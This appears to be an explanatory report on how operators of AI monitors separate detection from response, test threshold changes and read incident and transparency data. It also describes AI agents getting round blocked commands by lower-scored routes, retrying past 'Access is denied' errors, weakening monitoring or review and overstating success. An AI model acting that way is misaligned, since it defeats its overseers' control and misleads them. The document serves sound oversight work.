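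Report-only mode can protect a site from its operators' mistakes. If the new list omits the company that processes the site's payments, the reports show the omission before any customer finds the payment form missing.

The number of reports may still differ from the number of blocks under enforcement. Suppose a forbidden script loads three more scripts from forbidden sources. Report-only mode records four violations, but enforcement would record one, because the first script would never run to load the others. If the page instead tries a second source when the first is unavailable, enforcement could cause violations that report-only mode never recorded.

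Wazuh's *From monitor to enforce* describes the same approach in Lumen, a security tool that checks what a company's computers exchange with AI services. A new installation only logs what it finds. Lumen redacts or blocks content only after an administrator has changed two settings, one for the rule and one for the computer. If the rule is set to "block" but the computer is still in monitoring mode, the record shows both the action taken and the one intended. The administrator can also see how many interactions the policy would have blocked in the past 24 hours.

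That number is always zero under the default policy, because every rule in that policy specifies only a log entry. A one-day test can also miss a faulty rule, since a rule that wrongly blocks one action a day on average would wrongly block none on 37% of days.

In Lumen, detection also depends on the response policy. A detector runs only if a rule refers to it, so deleting its only rule to stop the log entries also stops the detector. Wazuh tells administrators to add a rule at the "log" level to find out what it would catch. Shadow mode can also fail. In older versions of Lumen, some components kept redacting and blocking on computers set to monitoring, so an operator should confirm with a harmless test case that shadow mode takes no action.

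A rule in shadow mode gives no protection. Wazuh warns that a password in a prompt still reaches the AI company. An operator should therefore leave the old response in force while testing a new one, as a website can with its two lists. Lumen masks the password in its own records, which protects privacy but prevents a future detector from examining the original text.

### Sampling on both sides of a threshold

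Banks use software to look for signs of money laundering, and analysts investigate the transactions it flags. To test the threshold for flagging, many banks also have analysts investigate a sample of transactions just below it, a practice known as below-the-line testing. The bank has reason to lower the threshold if the sample contains many suspicious transactions, and to raise it if alerts just above the threshold almost never uncover suspicious activity.

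Such a sample tests only the placement of the threshold, so it is narrower than an audit of all unflagged cases. In the 100,000-action example, about 55 actions a day score between 2.9 and 3.0, just below the threshold for human review. Reviewing all of them for a week would turn up about 28 bad actions among 388, or odds of 1 to 13. Review is worthwhile at odds of 1 to 11 or better, so the threshold is about right. Chance could move the estimate anywhere between roughly 1 to 9 and 1 to 20, so the sample can rule out a badly misplaced threshold but is too imprecise for fine-tuning.

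The same sample gives almost no information about bad actions that score 1. A bank that tests only transactions just below the threshold could likewise miss launderers who split their money into many small payments. It also needs to check some transactions across the whole range of scores, using the same weighting as for audits. Analysts judge only whether a transaction looks suspicious, so the sample will not reveal laundering that both the software and the analysts tend to miss.

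Some payment firms let through a small random share of the suspect payments they would normally refuse, then wait to see which ones the cardholders dispute. Like an operator who spares a random group of actions, the firm learns how many good payments it has been refusing. It can estimate its likely loss in advance from the size of the payments. It can also exclude large payments, but the result then applies only to smaller ones.

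The firm should make the random choice once for each card or account. If it chose again at every attempt and let 5% through, a fraudster who tried the same payment 20 times would have a 64% chance of getting it through at least once. An AI agent that retries a blocked command would have the same advantage.

### A change procedure for an AI monitor

These practices suggest a sequence for changing how an operator responds to an AI monitor's scores.

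| Step | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|
| 1. Fix the detector and give it a version number | The operator credits the new response with an effect that came from changed scores |
| 2. Store the raw score of every case | Cases below the old threshold are missing when someone wants to test a new one |
| 3. Replay the new response rule on stored cases | The rule floods reviewers, or contains a threshold that no case can reach |
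| 4. Run the rule in shadow mode on live cases | The rule works on old records but fails on current traffic |
| 5. Apply it to a random share of sessions or accounts | A harmful side effect reaches everyone, or a change in traffic looks like an effect of the rule |
| 6. Check planted cases and reviewer load | Flags stop reaching reviewers, or reviewers become too busy to judge them |
| 7. Keep a way back | A bad rule stays in force while staff work out how to repair it |

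The first step has to cover everything that can affect a score: the model, its instructions, the evidence it reads and any software that processes its answer. This is difficult for the reviewers in Claude Code and Codex because their instructions contain the policy. Their operators should either move the policy into ordinary software or treat each edit to it as creating a new detector. An outside supplier may also change its model without notice. Scoring the same few hundred stored cases every week would reveal this, if the operator knows how much the scores normally vary between runs.

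For the second step, DMARC reports are a good model. Each record should contain the score, the versions of the detector and the response rule, the intended response, the actual response and the reason for any difference. It should also contain any other context the rule uses, such as whether the action is reversible. Replaying a response rule requires only these fields. Testing a new detector requires the original commands and messages, which take more storage and may contain private data. An operator might therefore keep them only for flagged cases and a random sample of the rest.

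Google advises that measurements no dashboard or alert uses are candidates for removal, but scores below the alert threshold need to be an exception. Nobody looks at a score of 1.5 on an ordinary day, but operators need such scores to work out what a lower threshold would have done.

Replay takes little effort and can reveal surprises. In the example, stored scores would show that lowering the review threshold slightly, from 3 to 2.5, would raise daily reviews from 166 to about 670 and flag 19 more bad actions. At two minutes per review, the daily work would rise from 5.5 to 22 hours. Replay can also expose rules that never apply. Google describes an alert set to go off when a service uses 2% of its error budget in an hour. For a service with a 90% target, even a total outage uses only 1.4% in that time, so the alert could never go off.

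Shadow mode then tests the rule in the live system, where a field may be missing, a check may take too long or the mix of tasks may have changed. The operator should compare the shadow results with the replay and investigate any large difference before going further. A rule that only logs can still do damage. In 2019, evaluating such a rule exhausted Cloudflare's processors and caused an outage.

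Staff can plant bad actions to test whether the rest of the system still works. Suppose they plant 100 before the change and 100 similar ones after it. If the monitor flags the same share each time but reviewers catch 90% of the flagged cases before the change and only 75% after it, the reviewers are probably overloaded. Google recommends artificial requests for testing services with few users, but warns that they cover only some kinds of request and that their success can hide failures affecting real users.

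New response rules often go wrong. Google attributes about 70% of its outages to changes in a live system and recommends gradual rollouts, fast detection of problems and safe ways to reverse a change. The operator of an AI monitor should be able to restore the old response rule by changing a single setting, and should decide in advance what would trigger its return. For example, staff might restore it if the review queue exceeds eight hours of work or if wrongful blocks double.

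Restoring the old rule does not undo what the new one did. Suspended accounts stay suspended until someone reinstates them, and nobody can take back a report to the police. The operator should therefore keep new reporting rules in shadow mode longer than new blocking rules, with a person checking each report the rule would have sent. Someone also has to decide which rule applies to cases already in the queue.

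### When replay cannot show what a blocked agent would do

Some changes to the response also affect which actions the monitor scores later. When the system blocks a command, the agent receives a refusal and does something else. It might ask the user for permission, choose a safer command or reach the same harmful result in a way that the monitor scores lower. Every later action in the session may therefore differ from the stored record. Replay can show that a new rule would have blocked the seventh command in a session, but the agent issued the recorded eighth command after the seventh had run. Shadow mode has the same limitation, because it also lets the seventh command run.

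This objection is correct, and keeping better records would not resolve it. The remaining option is to randomly assign one of the two responses to each real session and compare the results.

Suppose an operator logs suspicious file deletions and wants to block them instead. Backups can restore every file involved, so the harm from either response is limited. With logging alone, agents would make 200 bad deletions in every 40,000 sessions. Based on replay, blocking would prevent 160 of them.

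| | Bad deletions completed |
|---|---|
| Old rule, live sessions | 200 |
| New rule, predicted by replay | 40 |
| New rule, live sessions | 80 |

In this invented result, the block prevented 120 bad deletions instead of the 160 that replay predicted, because the agent found another way in 40 cases. The 95% interval for the number prevented is about 87 to 153, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the shortfall. With 10,000 sessions in each group and the same rates, the estimate would be 30, with an interval of 14 to 46. That interval would include the 40 that replay predicted, so the trial could not show that replay was wrong.

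The comparison works only if the operator counts completed deletions the same way in both groups. Counting flags instead could miss deletions, because the agent's second route may not raise a flag. Staff who don't know which rule applied could check how the files changed during each session against what the user asked for.

A live comparison can also separate the effect on detection from the effect on behaviour. The system treats both groups alike until the first flag in a session, so with the same monitor and random assignment, the first flagged actions should have similar scores in both groups. If the scores differ by more than chance would explain, something is wrong with the assignment or the monitor, or users have already adapted to earlier sessions. Differences after the first flag show how agents and users react to the response. The operator should again assign whole accounts, not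 single sessions.

The two groups can still affect each other. If the new rule sends more cases to the same reviewers, those reviewers will have less time for the old group's cases too, and the comparison will understate the damage. Separate reviewers for each group would avoid this. A trial of a few weeks will also miss slow adaptation, such as the changes that mailing lists made over ten years. The operator can keep a small random group on the old rule after the trial, as long as the harm in that group stays acceptable.

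Operators can also restart an agent from an earlier point, which is impossible with a person. If they have saved the session's state and a copy of the files, they can return the agent to the blocked command in an isolated environment and give it the new refusal. Repeating this many times would show how often the agent looks for another way to do what was blocked. It would not show how real users answer requests for permission, and the agent may behave differently if it recognises the test. But it puts nobody at risk, so it is a sensible first test when withholding the response from live sessions would be too dangerous.

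When a single unblocked action could do severe harm, such as releasing customers' medical records, operators have to limit the live comparison to protective responses, such as blocking the action with a written reason and holding it for human review. They would learn which response leads to fewer further attempts and less lost work, but not how much harm would occur without protection.

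## Incidents in which detection and response came apart

When an experiment would put lives or private records at risk, most of the evidence about failed responses comes from past incidents. This evidence is skewed because people mostly investigate flags that were followed by a disaster. Suppose a monitor flags 10,000 accounts a year for talk of violence, and five of their owners later attack someone. An investigator who starts from those five attacks will find a flag before every one, even though only 1 in 2,000 flags was followed by an attack.

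Hindsight also makes a flag look clearer than it was. In experiments that the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published in 1975, people who knew how a historical episode had ended judged that ending more likely than people who didn't know did. Incident reports can show how a warning got lost between the monitor and the response, but not how often this happens or whether a different rule would have done more good than harm across all the cases it covered.

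### Tumbler Ridge: an account banned but not reported

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and younger brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. Eleven days later, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 without referring her to police.

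O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, described the decision in a letter to Canada's minister for AI. An automated system detected the account in June 2025 and sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's usage policy and whether to refer her to police. About a dozen employees read the posts, according to Van Dort's *Closing the Reporting Gap*. OpenAI banned the account for breaking the policy. A referral required "credible and imminent planning", which the company says it did not identify.

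The attack came nearly eight months after the review, so reviewers who saw no imminent plan in June may have been right. If so, the fault would be in the rule that a plan had to be imminent before anyone called the police.

*New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports a different account from the people suing OpenAI. They allege that the company's investigations team found a credible threat to real people and recommended alerting the RCMP, Canada's federal police, but that the global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled the recommendation. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denies that the head of global affairs was involved in the decision or that public relations played any part in it.

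These accounts imply different failures, which need different remedies.

| What may have happened in June 2025 | What failed | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers underestimated the danger | Detection, at the human stage | Better evidence or expert advice |
| Reviewers recognised the danger, but the rule required an imminent plan | The response rule | Wider criteria for referral |
| Reviewers found that the case met the rule, but managers overruled them | Compliance with the rule | Limits on who may override a referral, with a written reason |

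A record that listed the reviewers' assessment separately from the final decision would show which row is correct. The conversations alone can't settle this, because they contain what the reviewers could read but not what they concluded.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the same account to police if it discovered the account today. By then, the company had brought in mental health and behavioural experts to help assess difficult cases, which may improve detection. It had also made its referral criteria more flexible, because a user may be dangerous without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack with a chatbot. Since OpenAI made both changes, its statement does not show whether the new criteria alone would have led to a referral.

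The company also made the statement 16 days after the shooting, when it knew what the user had done. A fairer test would mix the June 2025 file with files from other banned accounts and give them all to reviewers who don't recognise the case. The share of the other files they refer would matter as much as their decision on this one, because reviewers who refer every file would also refer this one.

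OpenAI says it began revising its criteria "several months" before the letter. If the wider criteria took effect before 10 February, reviewing old bans under them might have led to a referral in time. O'Leary does not give the date of the change or mention any such review. An operator who loosens a reporting rule should apply it to stored cases as well as new ones, starting with the most serious. Replaying stored cases tests the rule, but it also matters because some of the people in those files may still be dangerous.

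### The second account

After police released the attacker's name, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second ChatGPT account. The company had a system for finding banned users who return, but it missed her. This was a failure of detection, because no referral rule could have helped with an account that staff did not know about.

Banning the first account may have made later detection harder. A new account has no history to make its next message look suspicious, and a banned user has a reason to be more careful. If OpenAI had left the first account open and watched it, staff might have seen the user's later conversations, but she would also have kept a tool the company believed she was misusing. Linking new accounts to banned ones avoids that choice when it works, but stronger linking requires collecting more information about everyone who signs up.

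O'Leary promised to improve detection of repeat offenders and, separately from the referral criteria, to regularly review the thresholds that automated systems use to detect potential violence. Lowering those thresholds would send more conversations to reviewers, but it would not have changed the decision on the first account, because reviewers had already read it.

### The case for a high referral threshold

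A report to the police can harm someone who was never going to hurt anyone. Van Dort notes that officers may startle the person they visit, and that the encounter can then escalate. Users write to ChatGPT about anger, fiction and private fears, and O'Leary emphasises the privacy of the vast majority who use it responsibly. If people expect a report, some may stop mentioning violent thoughts or move to an unmonitored service. The operator would then lose the chance to direct them to support and the evidence its monitor needs.

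A single case doesn't provide the numbers needed to calculate the size of the trade-off. We can compare two hypothetical rules using the 10,000 flagged accounts, which include five future attackers.

| | Strict rule | Looser rule |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts referred to police | 100 | 2,000 |
| Future attackers among them | 2 | 4 |
| Other people among them | 98 | 1,996 |

The looser rule reports 949 more harmless people for each additional attacker. If police can prevent half of the attacks they hear about, they will investigate about 1,900 harmless people for each additional attack prevented. Many people would accept that to prevent a mass shooting. But if one visit in 1,000 ended in a death, the additional visits would cause about two deaths for each attack prevented. The looser rule would still save lives on balance if a typical attack killed eight people, but not if it killed one.

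A milder response could justify a lower threshold. Van Dort proposes that companies send serious threats to a tip line, where independent experts would decide whether to inform the police. A mistaken referral to those experts takes away some of the user's privacy but does not send police to their home. The experts could also see reports from several companies, which might reveal a pattern that no single company could see. They would need enough staff to read the reports promptly, or the reports would be delayed at the tip line instead of at the companies.

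This proposal is modeled on the American law on child abuse images, which requires companies to report material they know about but not to search for it. A similar law for threats of violence could weaken detection, because a company could avoid difficult reports by searching less. A reporting duty would therefore work better alongside some check on how well each company searches.

Van Dort writes that American and Canadian law allow a company to disclose user data in an emergency but do not require it to report a credible threat. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to inform the authorities promptly of suspected threats to life. The B.C. government (2026) wants clear reporting thresholds for all AI companies in Canada. A common rule would make the companies' responses more alike, but two companies that followed it could still report very different shares of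 dangerous users if one had a better monitor.

### The British Columbia lawsuit

British Columbia sued OpenAI in a California federal court on 21 September 2026. Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting* reports the province's central allegation that OpenAI's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to notify police. Owen (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*, reports that the province also says one call to the RCMP could have prevented the Tumbler Ridge school shooting. That claim depends on what officers would have found and done in the months after a call, which a record of OpenAI's decision can't establish.

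By November, OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, faced 41 lawsuits over the shooting, including the province's. McIntyre (2026), in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*, reports that OpenAI and Altman asked the court to dismiss all of them. They argue that they had no duty to warn police and that the US First Amendment's protection of free speech covers conversations with chatbots. One plaintiff, whose wife died at the school, relies on a California case that requires psychotherapists to protect people whom their patients threaten. OpenAI responds that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist.

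If the court accepted such a duty, the law would set part of the response rule, and a flag that a company reviewed but didn't act on could become evidence against the company. Companies might then report more borderline cases, much as security analysts who fear losing a contract forward more alarms.

On 3 December the judge refused OpenAI's request to keep all the attacker's chat logs secret, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). Most of the logs are due to become public on 8 December, without the passages about weapons and explosives. Altman has apologised to the town for not alerting police to the banned account. No court has yet decided whether the allegations about OpenAI's internal decision are true.

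### Uber: a delay to avoid false alarms

In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a dark road in Tempe, Arizona. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (US National Transportation Safety Board, 2019) reconstructs what the software had detected.

| Time before impact | What the software registered | What the system did |
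|---|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | An object, which it took for a vehicle | No braking |
| 5.2 to 1.5 seconds | An object that it kept reclassifying, for instance as a bicycle or "other" | No braking for a collision |
| 1.2 seconds | A bicycle in the car's path | Held back braking for one second |
| 0.2 seconds | A collision that braking could no longer prevent | Sounded an alert and began to slow the car |

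Uber had added the one-second delay because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. The delay gave the software time to confirm the hazard and the human operator time to take over. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision entirely. Uber had also switched off the car maker's emergency braking during automated driving. The operator was looking at a phone, which the Board named as the probable cause of the crash.

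The software registered an object 5.6 seconds before impact, but took another 4.4 seconds to recognise a coming collision. Each time it reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't predict her path. People often say the car detected a pedestrian but was not allowed to brake, which describes only the last second.

A rough calculation shows that the delay made the crash worse, but that better detection could have prevented it. The car was travelling at about 43 miles per hour when the delay began. Braking hard at that moment would have cut the impact speed from 39 to roughly 15 miles per hour, if the brakes had taken full effect at once. Braking hard 5.6 seconds before impact would have stopped the car in about a quarter of the available distance.

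Uber later changed the system's response by removing the delay, letting the system brake to reduce the force of an unavoidable collision, and keeping the car maker's emergency braking on. It also changed detection by having the software keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changed.

### Target: alerts that needed a person to act

In November 2013, thieves entered the network of the American retailer Target and installed software that stole payment card data from its tills. Staff of the US Senate's commerce committee (2014) reviewed the theft in *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach*, drawing largely on press reports.

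Target's malware detector raised alerts on 30 November, when the thieves installed tools to move the stolen data out of the network, and again on 2 December, when the data began to leave. A monitoring team in Bangalore passed the warning to the security team in Minneapolis, which did not act on it. The detector could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target had reportedly switched that function off. Target confirmed the theft and removed most of the malware only after the US Justice Department contacted it on 12 December. The thieves took details of about 40 million cards and personal information on up to 70 million customers.

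The detector raised its alerts before any data had left, so Target needed a better response to alerts more than it needed a better detector. Switching off automatic deletion may have been reasonable, because deleting a harmless program from a retailer's network just before Christmas could also do damage. But it meant that an alert was useful only if someone in Minneapolis acted on it. An intermediate response, such as isolating the affected server until a person had looked at it, might have protected the data with less risk to the shops than deletion.

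Target said its team had evaluated the activity and decided it did not warrant immediate follow-up. Whether that decision was careless depends on how many similar alerts the team received that week and how many were harmless. If nearly all were harmless, the same decision would have been right on most other days. Target's chief information officer resigned in 2014, and the company appointed its first chief information security officer. In 2017 it agreed to pay $18.5 million to settle claims by 47 states and the District of Columbia.

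### Cloudflare: a rule that only recorded matches

Cloudflare filters web traffic for other companies' sites. On 2 July 2019 it released a new rule for detecting malicious scripts, set to record matches without blocking anything. The rule still took down sites around the world for 27 minutes. Graham-Cumming (2019), then the company's chief technology officer, explains the failure in *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019*.

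Record-only mode kept the rule from blocking legitimate requests, but the rule still had to search each request for a pattern of text. The pattern could match the same characters in so many ways that checking some requests took an enormous number of steps. Processors across Cloudflare's network reached full load, and traffic fell by up to 82%.

Cloudflare normally released software in stages, but it sent firewall rules everywhere within seconds to respond quickly to new attacks. It released this rule the same way, even though recording matches was not urgent. Staff then had trouble reaching the controls to switch the firewall off because their internal tools depended on the failing network.

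The company restored a limit on processor use that an earlier change had removed by mistake. It also introduced staged releases for firewall rules and planned to adopt a matching method with a guaranteed running time. An AI monitor's operator faces a similar risk if a trial detector shares computing capacity with the live one. A slow trial could make live checks time out, and a system that blocks actions whenever a check times out would stop harmless work. The operator can avoid this by running the trial on separate machines, or on copies of actions after the actions have run.

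### Codex: one prompt for judgement and verdict

OpenAI released a new prompt for the reviewer in Codex, its coding agent, on 9 July 2026, according to the blog article *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis*. The article reports that the reviewer began to treat ordinary uploads of code to users' private repositories as attempts to steal data. It also describes false alarms about publishing software packages and replacing old passwords.

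OpenAI's release note of 13 July, which the article quotes, confirms part of this. The company restored the reviewer's previous policy, request format and tool behaviour after "rolling back a prompting regression". The note does not mention what the reviewer had blocked, so the article is the only source for the claims about uploads and packages. The article gives no count of wrongful blocks. It also collects complaints about a separate classifier that looks for hacking, which are not evidence about the reviewer.

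A mistake of the reported kind is plausible because OpenAI designed the reviewer to block sending private data to untrusted destinations, and uploading code to a private repository sends private data. Whether the repository counts as untrusted depends on a few words of policy and on how the model interprets them. When the same prompt also has the model decide whether to block, an edit meant to catch dangerous actions more often can change how the model classifies the destination, how readily it blocks, or both.

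The number of wrongful blocks doesn't show which of these causes was responsible. OpenAI could find out by running the same stored requests through both versions and comparing the risk ratings as well as the verdicts. The rollback restored the policy, request format and tool behaviour together, so the test should also change them one at a time.

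## What AI companies publish, and what a separate report would contain

When OpenAI restored its earlier reviewer prompt in Codex, it published no figures that would let an outsider tell whether detection or the response had gone wrong. Most of the figures AI companies do publish about their monitors are counts of flags or responses, and very few are estimates of how much real misconduct a monitor missed.

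### OpenAI's monitor of its own coding agents

OpenAI's staff use coding agents that can access some of the company's internal systems. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, describes a monitor that reads each session, including the agent's reasoning, within 30 minutes of its end and assigns a category and a severity level. In five months it read tens of millions of trajectories, which are records of everything an agent did on a task. About 1,000 set off a moderate-severity alert, many of them in deliberate tests, and no real conversation reached the highest level. The monitor also flagged every case that employees had reported separately. It covered more than 99.9% of traffic.

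The 0.1% describes what the monitor could observe, and the 1,000 alerts are flags. Neither figure shows how many alerts were correct or what investigators did about them. Tarre does describe one response, in which OpenAI rewrote the instructions that had encouraged an agent to try several ways around an "Access is denied" error. Similar incidents became rarer but did not stop.

The monitor's agreement with employees' reports does not measure its hit rate, because people report what they notice, and conspicuous misconduct is probably easier for a monitor to detect too.

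| Misconduct | Sessions | Staff report | Monitor flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous | 100 | 20 | 100 |
| Subtle | 900 | 0 | 270 |
| Total | 1,000 | 20 | 370 |

The monitor flags all 20 sessions that staff report, but its overall hit rate is 37%. The two figures would tend to agree only if staff reported a random sample of all misconduct. The number of reports also matters, but Tarre does not give it. With 20 reports, the hit rate on the kind of misconduct that staff report could still be as low as 86%, or 55% with five reports. OpenAI acknowledges that it cannot yet confidently measure misses on open-ended real traffic.

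### Seven denials in 10,000 actions

Trębacz and colleagues use an example of 10,000 actions to illustrate how Auto-review, the reviewer in Codex, works. Of these, 9,280 stay inside the sandbox and 720 go to the reviewer, which approves 713 and denies 7. Codex finds a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stops to ask the user after the other three.

All these numbers describe the response. OpenAI also says that Codex stops for human approval roughly 200 times less often than it would if users approved each request themselves. This figure describes the response too, and a reviewer that approved everything would score even better on it.

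The seven denials are consistent with very different amounts of misconduct. There may have been no bad actions among the 720 if all seven denials were mistaken. If they were all correct and the reviewer caught 90.3% of bad actions, as it did in synthetic tests, there were about eight bad actions, one of which it missed.

In production, OpenAI tracks how often actions go to review, how many the reviewer approves or rejects, how much delay review adds, how often users override the reviewer, and which commands it flags most. Those records would provide much of the content for a report on responses, but none measures how often problems go undetected.

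Anthropic gives a similar figure from Gusto, a payroll software company, where about 10% of sessions include a denial by Claude Code's classifier. Anthropic calls this evidence that the classifier is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks. But at the 0.4% false-alarm rate that Anthropic measured on its employees' actions, a session with 26 harmless checked actions would have a 10% chance of at least one denial. False alarms alone could therefore produce Gusto's figure.

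### Harm in sessions that a monitor had already flagged

Anthropic also compared harm in real use, using sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged and only from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as serious at 7 or above on a 10-point scale, where 7 is about the level of deleting rows from a production database. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested.

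This is closer to what users care about than a count of blocks is. But both percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they also depend on how readily the pipeline flags each kind of session. The totals in this example are invented.

| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Sessions the pipeline flags | 1,000 | 2,625 |
| Flagged sessions with serious harm | 63 | 63 |
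| Share of flagged sessions | 6.3% | 2.4% |
| Share of all sessions | 0.063% | 0.063% |

Here the two modes are equally harmful. This could happen if auto-mode sessions ran longer and set off more flags, or if the pipeline flagged attempts that the classifier had already blocked. The bias could also be in the opposite direction, which would make auto mode safer than the published gap suggests. Anthropic could narrow the possibilities by publishing the number of sessions and flags in each mode and auditing some unflagged sessions.

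Users choose their mode, so the two groups may also do different work. And manual approval does not mean that a person saw every command. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Some of the harm in the manual group may have come from these commands. That harm would be due to a fault in the response rule and would not be evidence of how carefully people read prompts.

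### More than 200 referrals to police

OpenAI announced on 30 October that it had made over 200 law enforcement referrals in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026). OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the steps that lead to a referral, but the announcement gave a number for only one of them.

| Step | Number in the announcement |
|---|---|
| Automated systems flag an account or conversation | None |
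| Trained staff read it in context, then dismiss it, ban the user or escalate the case | None |
| Investigators assess the overall risk | None |
| OpenAI notifies police of an imminent and credible risk | More than 200 |
| Users appeal against enforcement decisions | None |

If the next quarter's total were 300, the rise could come from more users, more threats, a better monitor or a looser referral rule. After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI promised to review its detection thresholds and made its referral criteria more flexible, so more than one of these may be changing at once.

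OpenAI says the referrals help disrupt violent plots and links to two news stories. In one, police accused a Brazilian farmer of planning to kill his son. The farmer spent 54 days in custody and denies guilt, and his lawyer argues that investigators received only his messages, not ChatGPT's replies. A count of referrals doesn't show what evidence each one contained or what happened to the person afterwards.

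OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering July to December 2026, with updates every six months. The report is meant to explain how the company trains its systems to detect, investigate and respond to violence and other harms, with anonymised examples and "relevant data". Rijo points out that OpenAI has not committed to publishing referrals by country, account bans or the number of chats it ends automatically.

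OpenAI's rules will also change during the half-year that the first edition covers. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks*, reports new limits on practical weapons information for under-18s. OpenAI also plans to let ChatGPT end chats with users who keep fixating on violence. It said in October that these safeguards would begin rolling out within weeks. A single total for the half-year would mix responses under the old and new rules, so OpenAI should divide its counts at the date of each change.

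Child-safety reports are somewhat easier to interpret. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026 to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for these reports. American law requires companies to report the child sexual abuse material they find, so OpenAI has less room to change its response rule. A change in the total is therefore more likely to reflect the amount of material or how thoroughly OpenAI searches. The total still doesn't show how much material OpenAI misses.

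### A measurement that triggers no response

Transluce, an AI research organisation, used a monitor only to estimate how common misconduct is. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) covers 8,600 real coding-agent sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection, and from Transluce's own work. A language model judged whether the agent had overstated its success or weakened monitoring or review without permission. The table shows the share of sessions with severe cases.

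| | SWE-chat | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Weakened monitoring or review | 1.9% of 4,990 | 0.0% of 3,671 |
| Overstated success | 1.8% of 4,788 | 0.1% of 3,627 |

Chance alone puts the 1.9% between about 1.5% and 2.3%, but the judge's own errors add to the uncertainty. If the judge's error rates are known, a standard correction gives the true share:

true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (hit rate − false-alarm rate)

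With a hit rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, the true share would be 2.0%. If the false-alarm rate were 1.5%, the true share would be 0.6%.

Transluce took particular care over false alarms. The fuller account of its method, also titled *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, describes how the researchers tested their written instructions on 100 random sessions, checking severe verdicts by hand and comparing the results with a small hand-labelled set. A second model then argued against each severe verdict. This step can remove false alarms, but it can't recover severe cases that the judge missed.

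A company's response can affect even this measurement. Transluce counts a case as severe if the conduct was flagrant or the consequences were serious, for example because unreviewed code went straight into production. If a company blocked such releases, some cases would no longer count as severe even though its agents were attempting the same conduct. Reporting flagrant conduct and serious consequences separately would avoid this.

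The rates in SWE-chat are hundreds of times higher than OpenAI's rate of moderate alerts, which was at most about 1 in 20,000 trajectories. This doesn't prove that OpenAI's monitor misses nearly everything, because OpenAI and Transluce define misconduct differently and study different agents, and Transluce found almost no severe cases in its own sessions. Each company therefore has to estimate its own base rate.

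### Monitors and enforcement in system cards

A system card is a developer's description of a model's tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) covers the monitor for hacking-related conversations in one section and action against accounts in another. The monitor first uses a fast classifier to pick out conversations about cybersecurity. A reasoning model then decides which category of threat a response belongs to, which determines whether the user may see it. When an account collects enough flags, OpenAI analyses it more closely and may warn the user, restrict access or ban the account.

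The response also depends on the customer's contract. Some customers have an agreement under which OpenAI retains none of their data. If these customers don't have special approval for security work, classifiers can block their high-risk messages. When OpenAI does keep a customer's data, it monitors use and acts against malicious users later. Its staff can review only the conversations it keeps, so they can't audit the ones in which these classifiers blocked a message.

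The card describes detection and enforcement separately, but neither section gives production counts or error rates, so a reader can't tell how many flags lead to a warning, or how many warnings go to people doing legitimate security work. OpenAI expects its monitor to flag some valuable work, which is partly why it runs an access programme for defenders.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misconduct as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI presents this as evidence of better behaviour, but the card also reports that Astra's conduct is harder to monitor than Sol's.

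Suppose Sol misbehaved in 100 tasks and the monitor caught 80. If Astra received 40 flags, it might have misbehaved in 50 tasks, with the monitor still catching 80% of them, or in 80 tasks, with the monitor catching only 50%. Astra also did better in OpenAI's other alignment tests, so at least part of the improvement is probably real. People could estimate how much misbehaviour the monitor missed by labelling a random sample of each model's unflagged tasks.

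OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) gives two purposes for monitoring Astra: to provide visibility into its behaviour and to add a layer of protection. Only the protection depends on a response to what the monitor detects. Inside OpenAI, the system pages staff who can stop a model's work. To judge the protection, an outsider would need to know how often the system paged staff and how quickly they acted.

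### What European law already requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act already makes online platforms record detection and decision separately. A platform that restricts a post or an account must explain why in a statement of reasons and send a copy to a public database. The European Commission launched the database in September 2023, according to *Automated Transparency* (2024). The Commission's *API and Schema* lists the fields of each statement. One required field records whether the platform detected the content automatically, and another records whether the decision was fully, partially or not automated.

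| Case | Automated detection | Automated decision |
|---|---|---|
| Software finds a post and removes it | Yes | Fully |
| Software finds a post and a moderator removes it | Yes | Not automated |
| A user reports a post and software removes it | No | Fully |

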